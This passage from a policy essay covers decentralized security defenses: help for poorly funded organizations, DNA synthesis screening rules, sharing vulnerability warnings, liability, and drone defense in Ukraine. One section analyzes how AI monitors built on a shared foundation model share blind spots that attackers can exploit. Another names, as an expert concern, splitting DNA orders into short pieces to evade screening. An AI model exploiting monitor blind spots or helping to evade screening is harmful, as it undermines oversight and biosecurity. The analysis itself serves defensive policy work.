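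Managed services could help where a person has to make decisions. Levy gives the example of a manufacturer with 200 employees and no security team, which can now buy a system that sorts alarms in seconds. The analysts who supervise the system have seen attacks on hundreds of thousands of other organizations. But Sophos sells such services, and Levy gives no figures showing that these services reduced break-ins at small organizations. He also concedes that AI could widen the gap, because well-run organizations will get more out of it.

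Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, because automated defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. Mistakes can also have much worse consequences for defenders than for attackers. If an AI attacker makes a mistake, its owner may lose $168 and can try again. If an AI defender wrongly decides that a hospital's records system is under attack and shuts it down, doctors lose access to those records. A small organization without experts has no good way to judge how much freedom to give such a system.

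The NCSC is more encouraging about the attacks it has seen so far. It says that established good practice could prevent nearly all of them, and that today's automated attacks are noisy and easy to detect. This is good news for organizations above the security poverty line, but those below it may be unable to follow good practice and may have nobody to notice even an obvious attack.

A new American program could provide better evidence. In October 2026, the US government began offering free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals (Geller, 2026, *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*). If officials chose at random which hospitals got help first, they could compare how quickly each group fixed known flaws and how often attackers got in. Counting enrolled hospitals or installed tools would not show whether anyone was safer.

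### What would help poor defenders?

| Remedy | What it mainly supplies | Main weakness | Can it work without a government or dominant vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Money | The recipient may be unable to use what it buys | Only if charities or richer partners pay |
| Shared services | Expertise | One provider's failure can expose all its clients | Yes, if the members can pay their share |
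| Duties on suppliers | Influence | Suppliers may raise prices or stop serving small customers | Partly, through joint purchasing |
| Replacing old systems | Capability | It is slow and expensive | Rarely, for the poorest |

A subsidy is the simplest remedy, but other needs compete for the money. The federal Rural Health Transformation Program pays out $10 billion a year from 2026 through 2030. According to an analysis that Meyer cites, the law that created the program will cut federal Medicaid spending in rural areas by $137 billion over ten years, so the program replaces only about 37 percent of the loss. A hospital that can barely pay its nurses is unlikely to spend a general grant on network security. A grant reserved for security would keep the money from going to other needs, but the hospital would still need someone who could spend it well.

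Hospitals can reduce the cost of monitoring by sharing staff. The five-person team that was too expensive for one hospital would cost each hospital $25,000 a year if 30 shared it. America has about 2,100 rural hospitals, so 70 such teams could monitor them all for roughly $53 million a year, about half of 1 percent of what the Rural Health Transformation Program pays out. The teams would not repair old equipment, and they might need more people if attacks became frequent. But the estimate suggests that basic monitoring is expensive mainly because each hospital has to buy it alone.

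Hospitals could set up such a team themselves, as farmers set up cooperatives to buy machinery, without needing a government or a large technology company. The main risk is that the team needs access to every member's network, so an intruder who gets into its systems could reach all 30 hospitals. The members would therefore have to protect the team's systems better than any of them protects its own.

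Joint purchasing could give small organizations some of the influence they lack. Nather advises them to band together with others that use the same suppliers, for example through industry associations. In *All Those Companies that Can't Afford Dedicated Security*, Schneier quotes a writer who observes that selling to a midsize company takes as much work as selling to a huge one, so vendors concentrate on the huge ones. Thirty hospitals that negotiate one contract look more like a large customer to these vendors.

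Joint purchasing fails when a supplier has no serious competitor, because the group can't credibly threaten to leave. A law requiring suppliers to ship products with safe settings and provide updates for a set number of years would also protect customers who belong to no group. These protections require a government unless the dominant vendor provides them voluntarily. A vendor that turns on automatic updates for everyone can protect millions of small customers in a day, which no cooperative could do, but those customers then depend on the vendor's judgment and security.

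Old equipment is the hardest problem. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed, calls for urgent investment, and expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. A hospital that replaces its scanners every ten years would on average replace only a fifth of them in those two years. Isolating the rest from the main network would cost much less than replacing them, but it takes expertise and some control over the network. A shared team could do this for a hospital that has the control but lacks the expertise.

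Without a government or a dominant vendor, cooperation can lift organizations that are slightly below the line and can pay a modest fee. It does much less for rural hospitals that lose money overall, which are more than a quarter of all rural hospitals, since even $25,000 adds to their losses. Charities can help some of them. Cisco describes one, Sightline Security, that assesses other nonprofits' security and helps them decide what to fix first. To reach all of them, a much wealthier funder must pay every year, because attackers' tools will keep improving after the first grant runs out.

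## How much central coordination does decentralized defense need?

A funder that pays for security at hundreds of hospitals every year is a central institution, even if it forbids nothing. Supporters of decentralized defense therefore can't avoid central bodies altogether and have to decide which kinds they can accept.

Coordination means helping separate parties act together through common standards, shared information or pooled money. Control means the power to forbid. The two differ in what happens to someone who refuses to take part. A town that ignores a shared list of software flaws misses some warnings but can carry on as before, whereas a company that exports advanced chips without a license breaks the law. Many institutions fall in between because they can't forbid anything but can put those who refuse at a disadvantage. Governments can also forbid defensive measures. American law,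 for example, restricts who may disable a hostile drone.

### How the web became encrypted

When a website uses encryption, nobody on the network between the site and its visitor can read or alter the pages. The site needs a certificate, which is a file vouching that the encryption key belongs to that web address. A company or nonprofit called a certificate authority issues it. In 2015 most certificates cost money, and somebody had to install and renew them by hand. About 40 percent of the pages that Firefox users loaded that year were encrypted, and by early 2020 the share had risen to 81 percent.

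One reason was a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt, which people from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan helped found. In December 2015 it began giving certificates to anyone for free. A website's own software requests the certificate, proves that it controls the address by publishing a number Let's Encrypt has chosen, and repeats the process before the certificate expires. In early 2020, Let's Encrypt served about 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and a yearly budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site.

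Free certificates made encryption easy, but website owners who saw no need for it could still do nothing. Browser makers then put pressure on them. From July 2018, Google's Chrome, which had more than half the browser market, labeled every unencrypted site "Not secure", which could make visitors nervous although Google had no power to forbid such sites. Hosting companies also began to turn on encryption for all their customers, so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed to the rise in encryption.

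Browser makers can ban a certificate authority by making their browsers stop trusting it. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of fake certificates. Someone used one of them to spy on Google users in Iran. The browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. Their decision protected the public, but it also showed that a few companies can shut down a business that websites in many countries depend on.

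The web is an encouraging precedent for defenses that software can install automatically. It is less helpful for defenses that require new equipment, such as replacing a hospital's scanners, because browser makers can't replace that equipment for the hospital.

### Why one careless DNA supplier matters

Some defenses depend on a chokepoint, a step that attackers must take and that few suppliers control. DNA synthesis is the main example in biology. Someone building a virus from its published genetic sequence usually needs synthetic DNA, either from a commercial supplier or from a benchtop machine that makes it in the laboratory.

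To screen an order, the supplier compares the sequence with a database of dangerous ones and verifies that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the material. If either check raises a concern, someone reviews the order before it ships. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that the comparison becomes less reliable when AI redesigns a sequence to keep its dangerous function without resembling a known threat.

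A supplier that doesn't screen can undo the work of all the others, but only if attackers can find it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio says it wants enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers are lax. It also sets goals for 2030 that include more than 80 percent of suppliers screening and 90 percent of suppliers recognizing dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

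Suppose that 80 percent of suppliers screen orders and that 90 percent of those would catch a given dangerous order. An attacker who picks a supplier at random then has a 72 percent chance of getting caught and a 28 percent chance of receiving the DNA, but one who knows of a supplier that doesn't screen succeeds every time. Secrecy about which suppliers screen therefore makes the average level of protection matter more than the lowest, as it did with the hidden radio transmitters in cars.

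The new American policy partly removes this advantage. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Honest laboratories need the list to know where they may buy, but an attacker can use it to look for suppliers that are not on it.

### Screening rules in late 2026

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, screening as a condition of public funding, and a legal duty that applies to everyone. The United Kingdom has voluntary guidance and the United States ties screening to public funding, while US and EU legislators are considering binding rules.

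The White House issued its DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher can lose federal funding for up to five years over a violation, which can also count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in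 October 2027.

The rule's main gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays other criticisms that experts made to the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that an attacker could split an order among several suppliers into pieces too short for the rule to cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rule leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that people can modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but notes that NIST has a lot of work to do quickly and may not get the money for it.

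The policy may not last, either, because a future president could overturn it by executive order. As *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts, the government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, when an executive order tied it to research funding. Another order overturned that arrangement in 2025.

Only Congress can create a lasting duty for every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen orders. S. 3741, a bill from January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening (Bergeson & Campbell, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January 2027. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter for mandatory screening,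 according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to want their competitors to pay for screening too. The cost of screening has also fallen. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) mentions free screening software and cites an estimate for Britain that each £1 spent on screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits, though any such estimate depends heavily on a guess about how likely an attack is.

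The British government published voluntary guidance in 2024. In August 2026, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that ministers were considering a law, but that British rules could achieve little unless other major centers of DNA synthesis also acted. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 to set a common framework, arguing that differing or absent national rules raise companies' costs and weaken prevention. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers held their first policy debate on the proposal on June 16, 2026.

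Global coverage may not require a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that if the United States requires screening from all suppliers that sell to its market, foreign suppliers may adopt it to keep their American customers. Browser makers put similar pressure on websites. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, and the requirement would have no effect on suppliers content to sell elsewhere.

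### Sharing warnings

Defenders also need to tell one another about flaws and attacks. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that a software maker, a hospital and a security company can be sure they are discussing the same one. The nonprofit MITRE has run the catalog since 1999. More than 400 organizations can assign numbers, but the US government pays for the program. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day, and the government extended it for eleven months only at the last minute. Some members of the catalog's board then announced a foundation to make it less dependent on one government, and in May the European Union opened its own database of flaws.

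A slower failure had already occurred. NIST adds details such as severity ratings to the catalog's entries, but in February 2024 it sharply cut back this work, leaving thousands of entries without the ratings that many organizations use to decide what to fix first. NIST now also has to verify DNA screeners, and its duties under the new policy are "subject to the availability of funding".

Companies in the same industry share warnings about attacks through sector centers. Banks set up one of the earliest after a 1998 presidential directive encouraged such centers. A bank that sees a new kind of attack can describe it to the others before the attackers reach them. Members usually pay fees, which banks can afford more easily than small towns can. Federal support used to make membership free at the center for American state and local governments. That support ended on September 30, 2025, and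 the center now charges, so the places least able to defend themselves are the most likely to miss the warnings.

Lawyers may advise a company not to share anything, in case a customer sues it or a regulator uses the information against it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 doesn't require anyone to share, but it removes much of that risk for companies that follow its rules, such as deleting irrelevant personal information first. Congress let the law lapse on September 30, 2025, the same day the support for the local governments' center ended. It revived the law that November through the end of January 2026, then extended it to September 30, 2026. Protection after that date depends on another renewal, so a company designing a long-term system for sharing warnings can't rely on it.

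| Institution | Who runs it | Who can be left out | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free web certificates | Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit | Owners on US sanctions lists | Sites have up to 90 days to switch to another issuer |
| Lists of trusted certificate authorities | A few browser makers | Any authority they distrust | Browsers can't recognize fake certificates |
| American DNA screening | NIST, the health department and private screeners | Unapproved suppliers and customers who fail the checks | Laboratories can't buy, or suppliers ship unchecked orders |
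| CVE catalog | MITRE, with US government money | Hardly anyone, since it is public | People confuse one flaw with another |
| Sector sharing centers | Mostly the members themselves | Organizations that can't pay or don't qualify | Each member learns only from attacks on itself |

A defense that needs only coordination can survive the loss of its central body, because another can usually take over. If one issuer of free certificates fails, websites can switch to another that follows the same open standard. Having a second catalog of software flaws is merely inconvenient. But a defense that needs the power to forbid tends to need a single set of rules. A second authority for DNA screening, for example, could make matters worse, because a supplier could choose whichever had the laxer rules.

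### Paying for shared defenses without a planner

The CVE catalog nearly lapsed, which shows the danger of relying on one funder. Buterin wants strong public funding for shared defenses because many companies make money by owning a central point of control, which d/acc avoids. But he does not want officials to choose the projects, since they may abuse that power or plan only for current conditions.

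One of his methods is quadratic funding, in which the number of donors counts for more than the size of their gifts. A project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one person's gift, and a common pool pays the difference between this amount and the gifts themselves. If 100 people give $100 each, the project receives $1 million. If one person gives $10,000, it receives only that $10,000. In practice the pool is limited, so the organizers scale the payments down.

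The method is vulnerable to false identities. A donor who splits $10,000 among 100 of them also obtains $1 million, so somebody has to verify that donors are real and different people. Buterin acknowledges that the method also becomes a popularity contest. Applications that people see every day attract gifts, while the obscure software underneath them gets nothing. A variant that pays projects for completed work relies on a small group of expert judges, which gives the judges' friends an advantage.

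His latest proposal, deep funding, tries to trace credit back to that obscure software. Jurors compare two projects that contributed to a third and estimate how much more one of them mattered. They don't have to say what a project is worth to humanity, which people are bad at judging. If a hospital records program earns $100,000 and jurors credit 30 percent of its success to an encryption library, the library receives $30,000, some of which may pass on to the software it uses. There are too many comparisons for people to make, so anyone may submit an AI model that fills in the rest, and the organizers combine the models to match the jurors' answers as closely as possible.

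These methods decentralize decisions about where money goes, but they don't raise the money. Someone has to fill the pool every year, and donors may free ride on one another, as defenders do under the sum rule. A tax would solve that problem, but it would require the government to fund the pool again, though not to judge each project.

### Who should be liable, and by what standard?

Buterin would use liability to get organizations to protect themselves. He would start with the people who use AI, since they decide what it does. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold liable the developers who build models and the deployers who offer them as a service. He describes this as a kind of tax on control. People may build things they don't control, but if they keep control, they have to use part of it for the public's benefit. This could give developers a reason to publish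 their models' weights, because they would then have less control. Buterin thinks the problem is manageable, partly because the most powerful models will probably stay closed. But open-weight models now trail them by only months, so the incentive to publish weights matters.

Another idea he considers underexplored is holding owners or operators liable when an AI takes over their equipment while causing catastrophic harm. If an AI hacked a company's servers and used them to help release a pathogen, the company would owe damages for failing to secure them. Everyone with computers or laboratory equipment would then have a reason to secure it, without anyone having to decide who may use AI.

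The incentive is weak when the possible harm is much larger than what the owner could pay. Suppose a company has $10 million in assets and a 1 in 10,000 chance of having its servers used in a $10 billion catastrophe. Preventing this is worth $1 million to society. But the company can lose no more than $10 million, so its expected loss is $1,000, and it has no reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged careless owners more. Buterin expects equipment owners to be better able to pay than users are, which is plausible for data centers but not for a rural hospital that already loses money.

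Varian's objection to strict liability for weakest-link goods would also apply to holding owners liable however careful they were. A negligence rule avoids this objection but requires someone to decide how much care is enough. Courts can do this, as an American appeals court did in 1932 in a case about two tugboats that had no working radios, missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. The court held the tugs' owner at fault even though few tugboat companies supplied radios, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. But the barges had sunk in 1928, and a standard set four years after a loss would be of little use against AI systems that change every few months.

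A regulator or standards body could write the rules in advance and revise them often, or insurers could do so through the terms of their policies. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, proposes a coalition of standards bodies, security agencies and industry groups that would set standards for defensive AI and test the products, so that small organizations would know which ones work. He also wants engineers and frontline operators to help design the tools. Each of these approaches would centralize decisions about how to defend, though not about who may use AI. Each would also encourage uniformity, because if a court or an insurer treats one product as proof of due care, everyone has a reason to buy it.

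### When everyone has the same defense

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the Windows computers it protects. The update made CrowdStrike's program try to read a 21st piece of information when it had only 20, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand because they crashed again whenever they started.

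CrowdStrike's faulty update disabled about 28 times as many computers as WannaCry infected, though no attacker was involved. Unlike WannaCry, it did not lock anyone's files. It spread so quickly because nobody had to decide to install it, which is also why automatic updates are good for poor defenders. CrowdStrike could have sent the update to 1 percent of its customers first and stopped when their machines failed, which would have limited the damage to roughly 85,000 computers. The company has since adopted such staged releases, but during a real attack they would make the other 99 percent wait longer for protection.

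AI monitors could share a less visible fault. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study groups of AI agents built on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt for particular tasks. They prove that, under their assumptions, adding more agents can't remove the risk created by the shared model, and adding more monitors can't eliminate the detection failures it causes.

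The reason is the same as for layers of defense that share an operating system. Suppose that a model has a blind spot covering a share b of attacks, and that each monitor also misses a share m of the others independently. The chance that k monitors built on this model all miss an attack is

b + (1 − b)mᵏ

Suppose a model's blind spots cover 2 percent of attacks (b), and each monitor built on that model independently misses 10 percent of the rest (m). One monitor then misses 11.8 percent of attacks. Three monitors built on the same model would all miss 2.1 percent, and even a thousand would all miss 2 percent. Three monitors built on different models with unrelated blind spots would all miss only 0.16 percent. The real gain may be smaller, because a model distilled from another may inherit its blind spots.

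Uniformity is more dangerous against a deliberate attacker, who can exploit the same blind spot every time. Nagaraj and Lee point out that the attacker's gain can grow with the number of agents that share a model while the cost of the attack stays the same. If a flaw costs $1 million to find and brings in $1,000 per victim, finding it loses money when 500 organizations have it but is very profitable when 100,000 do. They conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any single foundation model in advance. Their numbers are illustrative. Their stronger result, that monitoring can't substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible, assumes that reviewers can't intercept the harmful action.

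Diversity isn't always safer, however. Suppose two security products each have a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. If two separate networks use different products, the chance that both fall drops from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, though the chance that at least one falls rises to about 2 percent. But if all the machines are on one network and can reach each other, a flaw in either product lets the attacker in everywhere, so mixing products roughly doubles the risk. Diversity therefore works best between separate networks, or when several different monitors check the same activity.

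Diversity among monitors will not arise by itself, because each company has good reason to choose the best monitor available, and many will choose the same one. Someone has to track what they all use before anyone can warn that too many rely on the same monitor. Decentralized defense may therefore need a central body even to keep its monitors diverse.

### Is a chokepoint central control under another name?

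Supporters of licensing can object that DNA screening is the kind of control they want for AI, since an authority decides which suppliers may sell and customers who fail the checks can't buy. DNA screening does resemble some proposed AI controls. A benchtop DNA synthesizer that won't run until a remote screener approves the job is much like the AI chips in Buterin's hardware pause, which would stop working unless international bodies kept providing signatures. Anyone who accepts the synthesizer can't reject the chip merely because someone other than its owner controls whether it runs.

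Kapoor and Narayanan reply, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that controls on materials are much less burdensome than AI nonproliferation. They propose three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, it restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. DNA screening clearly shows the first sign. It also mildly restricts people who aren't responsible, since honest biologists have to prove who they are and sometimes wait. The November policy partly bypasses the normal process, because the White House issued it without a new law, though a statute could remedy that.

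Screening still does better than model licensing on the second point, because its burden falls on people who buy synthetic DNA. A rule that keeps a general-purpose model off the market also affects programmers, students and the defenders who would have used it to fix their software. Screening would give a corrupt official less power, too. An official who abused it could obstruct a rival's laboratory or a disfavored university, which would be a serious wrong, but could not use it to run an army or spy on a whole country, as someone with exclusive access to the strongest AI might.

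The reply holds only while there is a narrow material to control. As benchtop machines become cheaper and more common, screening will have to cover more laboratories, just as Toner's uranium inspectors would have to watch more land. Hacking has no comparable material, because the computer, internet connection and capable model that an attacker needs are things nearly everyone else needs too.

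## What do cheap drones show about distributed defense?

Cheap attack drones are also made mostly of parts that many other people need, such as small motors, batteries, cameras and ordinary chips. Governments have tried to restrict these parts, while Ukraine has built a defense out of thousands of sensors and small crews. Drones are therefore a rare case where a dangerous tool has already spread and people have tried both control and hardening on a large scale.

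The war in Ukraine involves two main kinds of cheap drone. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that explodes on impact. Its pilot steers it using video from its camera. A Shahed is a much larger propeller-driven drone of Iranian design. Russia now builds its own and sends them hundreds of kilometers to hit cities and power stations. In the summer of 2026 Russia began using large numbers of jet-powered Shaheds, which are faster and harder to stop.

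### What AI guidance adds

The cheapest defense against an FPV drone is jamming, which drowns out the pilot's radio signal with noise and usually makes the drone crash short of its target. AI guidance lets the drone finish the attack despite the jamming. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and software on the drone tracks the target and steers the last 100 to 1,000 meters, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

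The think tank CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Its report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, says that AI guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. Soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less. These are estimates from people who build or fly the drones, not results of a controlled test. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Reuters, 2025), a pilot likewise says that without the guidance his unit could not have hit what looked like a tank 20 kilometers away.

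Less than half of 1 percent of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024 definitely had AI guidance. Trench Art, a publication on military technology, reports that it spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range ones in 2026. Drones can also defeat jamming without AI by trailing a fiber-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fiber-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20 percent.

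Russia also has long-range drones that guide themselves, and it struck Kyiv with them on December 2, 2026. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, adds that some Russian designs can find, select and hit a target without an operator. As more drones work without radio links and satellite navigation, defenders have to rely more on stopping them physically.

### How Ukraine stops them

Ukraine first has to detect an incoming drone. It has mounted thousands of microphones on poles, at roughly $500 each, to pick up the sound of Shahed engines. Software combines the audio with radar data to calculate where the drone is heading, and crews along its path receive a warning on a tablet.

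Defenders then use several layers of protection to try to stop it. Soldiers fire machine guns from the backs of trucks, and aircraft carry guns too. Electronic units feed the drone false satellite signals to steer it off course, though the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Better late than never* (2026) notes this works less well than it used to. Near the front, troops hang nets over roads to catch small FPV drones. Nets are the most decentralized defense because they need no warning network, but they can't stop a Shahed.

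The newest layer is the interceptor drone, a small, fast aircraft that a crew flies into the attacker. Ukraine began developing them in 2024, and by January 2026 its forces were receiving more than 1,500 a day, according to a defense ministry figure reported by Euronews (2026). Ukraine's commander-in-chief at the time credited interceptors with over 70 percent of the Shaheds shot down around Kyiv that February. Romanenko (2026), *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*, reports a much lower figure from the Air Force. Both figures can be right, because the Air Force counted every kind of Russian drone across the whole country.

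Kossov's *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026) traces the recovery that followed a poor 2025. The later figures in the table come from Fenbert's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026), Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026), and The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine's jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026).

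| Date | Drones | Share stopped | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | All long-range drones | 80.2% | Kossov |
| March 2026 | All long-range drones | 90% | Kossov |
| September 2026 | Jet-powered | About 55% | President Zelensky |
| October 2026 | Jet-powered | 77%, then about 74% | Institute for the Study of War |
| Late November 2026 | Jet-powered | 77% | Ukrainian General Staff |
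| Late November 2026 | Other drones | 91% | Ukrainian General Staff |
| December 2026 | Jet-powered | At least 80% | General Drapatyi, commander-in-chief |
| December 2026 | Ordinary Shaheds | 95–100% | General Drapatyi |

Most of these figures come from one side in a war, and that side has reason to make its defenses look good. The trend is more believable than any single number, partly because Ukrainian officials also reported the bad months, and Drapatyi called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation".

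A defense can improve rapidly and still leave people nearly as exposed if attacks increase about as fast. In September, Russia launched 2,730 jet-powered drones, or about 640 a week, and about 290 a week got past the defenses. By the last week of November, the interception rate had risen from 55 to 77 percent, but Russia was launching about 1,100 a week. That week 255 got through, only about a tenth fewer than in September.

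### What does one interception cost?

A Ukrainian P1-Sun interceptor costs about $3,000, according to a defense ministry adviser quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026). The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says more than 60 percent of interceptor missions succeed. At 60 percent, a crew uses an average of 1.7 interceptors per kill, at a cost of about $5,000. President Zelensky estimates the cost at about $10,000 per kill, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective at Intercepting "Shaheds"*.

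Public estimates of a Shahed's price usually range from $20,000 to $50,000. At $35,000 each, an attack with 100 Shaheds costs Russia $3.5 million. Stopping 90 of them costs Ukraine between $450,000 and $900,000. Russia therefore pays $350,000 for each of the ten that get through.

Doing the same work with 90 Patriot missiles would cost at least $270 million, based on Just Security's price of more than $3 million each. Supply is also limited. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced type last year, and Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months.

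The comparison somewhat understates Ukraine's costs, because interceptors also need crews, radars and warning networks, which Ukraine has to pay for even when there are no attacks. Russia can also make the cost ratio worse for Ukraine by mixing in decoys. An Air Force spokesman told RBC-Ukraine that Russia launches cheap drones such as the Gerbera by the hundreds to exhaust the defense. If a decoy costs less than the $5,000 to $10,000 needed to shoot it down, Ukraine spends more on each one than Russia does, unless crews can recognize decoys and let them pass.

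Jet engines have changed the calculation again. If 20 percent of jet-powered drones get through but only 5 percent of ordinary ones do, a jet-powered drone is worth four times as much to Russia as an ordinary one. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counts about 350 launches of jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. It argues that interceptors had given Ukraine an advantage in the spring, but that its leaders failed to anticipate Russia's next step.

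### Operation Spiderweb

All these defenses rely on warning, and Russia had none when Ukraine attacked several of its air bases with small drones on June 1, 2025. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had hidden 117 drones under the roofs of wooden cabins, which trucks carried deep into Russia. The drivers reportedly didn't know what they were carrying. Near the bases, the roofs opened by remote control, and pilots in Ukraine used Russian mobile phone networks to fly the drones at parked bombers. The SBU said that AI guidance took over when a drone lost its signal. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine.

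Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps 10. Even the lower estimate is a very good return for drones that cost at most a few thousand dollars each, because Russia no longer makes some of the bombers it lost.

Russia had strong air defenses along its borders, but the attack started inside them. To prevent another, it would have to protect every base separately or inspect an enormous number of trucks. Protecting the bases is fairly manageable, since there are only dozens and a solid hangar stops a small drone. Doing the same for every power substation, fuel depot and railway yard would be far harder. The operation therefore supports hardening a few very valuable targets, but for thousands of ordinary ones it better supports detecting the plot. The SBU prepared for about eighteen months, which gave Russia many chances to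 notice.

European countries have had a milder version of the same problem. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, where fighter jets shot down a few of them with missiles that cost many times as much as the drones. Later that month, drone sightings closed Copenhagen's airport for nearly four hours, and in October they closed Munich's on two successive nights. In November, people reported drones over Kleine Brogel, a Belgian air base, and the defense minister said a jammer had failed to stop one. Dutch soldiers fired at drones over their base at Volkel that month but recovered none. Investigators never confirmed many of these sightings, and some may have been ordinary aircraft or stars. But an airport has to close for a suspected drone as well as a real one, so better detection would help even if nobody had to shoot.

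### Who controls the parts?

Conflict Armament Research, a group that examines weapons recovered from battlefields, took apart Iranian drones that Russia used in 2022. It traced the components to more than 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories, and 82 percent came from companies based in the United States. Most were ordinary commercial parts. A chip may pass through several distributors before it reaches a drone factory, so its maker often doesn't know where it went.

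Engines are bigger and have fewer makers, which should make them easier to control. Russia's Garpiya, a drone closely related to the Shahed, uses an engine from a factory in the Chinese city of Xiamen. The European Union put sanctions on that factory in 2024. Reuters found in July 2025 that the engines were still reaching Russia through other companies, which labeled them as refrigeration units.

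The restrictions did raise prices. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that restricted goods China sold to Russia rose 87 percent in price after the invasion, compared with 9 percent for the same goods sold elsewhere. If a drone contained $5,000 worth of such parts before the war, the extra cost would be about $4,000. Finding new middlemen and redesigning drones around available parts must also have taken time, though nobody has a good estimate of how many drones Russia would otherwise have built. Mass production more than made up for the added cost. Ukrainian intelligence told CNN that a Shahed-type drone cost Russia about $200,000 in 2022 and $70,000 in 2025. Those figures are higher than most outside estimates, but the cost clearly fell.

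China is better placed than any Western government to restrict drones, since it makes so many of their motors, batteries and cameras. It has limited exports of some drone equipment since September 2023, but it hasn't treated Russia and Ukraine alike. CSIS says China bans the sale of key drone and electronic components to Ukraine, while Harasym and colleagues cite a report that a Chinese state-owned company sent Russia 46 tonnes of raw material for carbon fiber in early 2026. Interceptors need much the same parts as attack drones, so whoever controls the supply of those parts can weaken the defense as easily as the attack.

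The United States also restricts foreign drones and was preparing in July 2026 to extend the restrictions to more drone components, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The restrictions protect American buyers from equipment they may not be able to trust, but they do little to stop an attacker, who can build a drone from parts made for toys and camera equipment. Controls on advanced AI chips have a better chance of working, because very few factories can make those chips.

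### Who may jam or shoot?

A homeowner can install a software update without asking anyone, but jamming a drone may also cut off the neighbors' phones, and shooting one down may drop it on someone. Governments therefore have a good reason to limit who may jam or shoot down drones.

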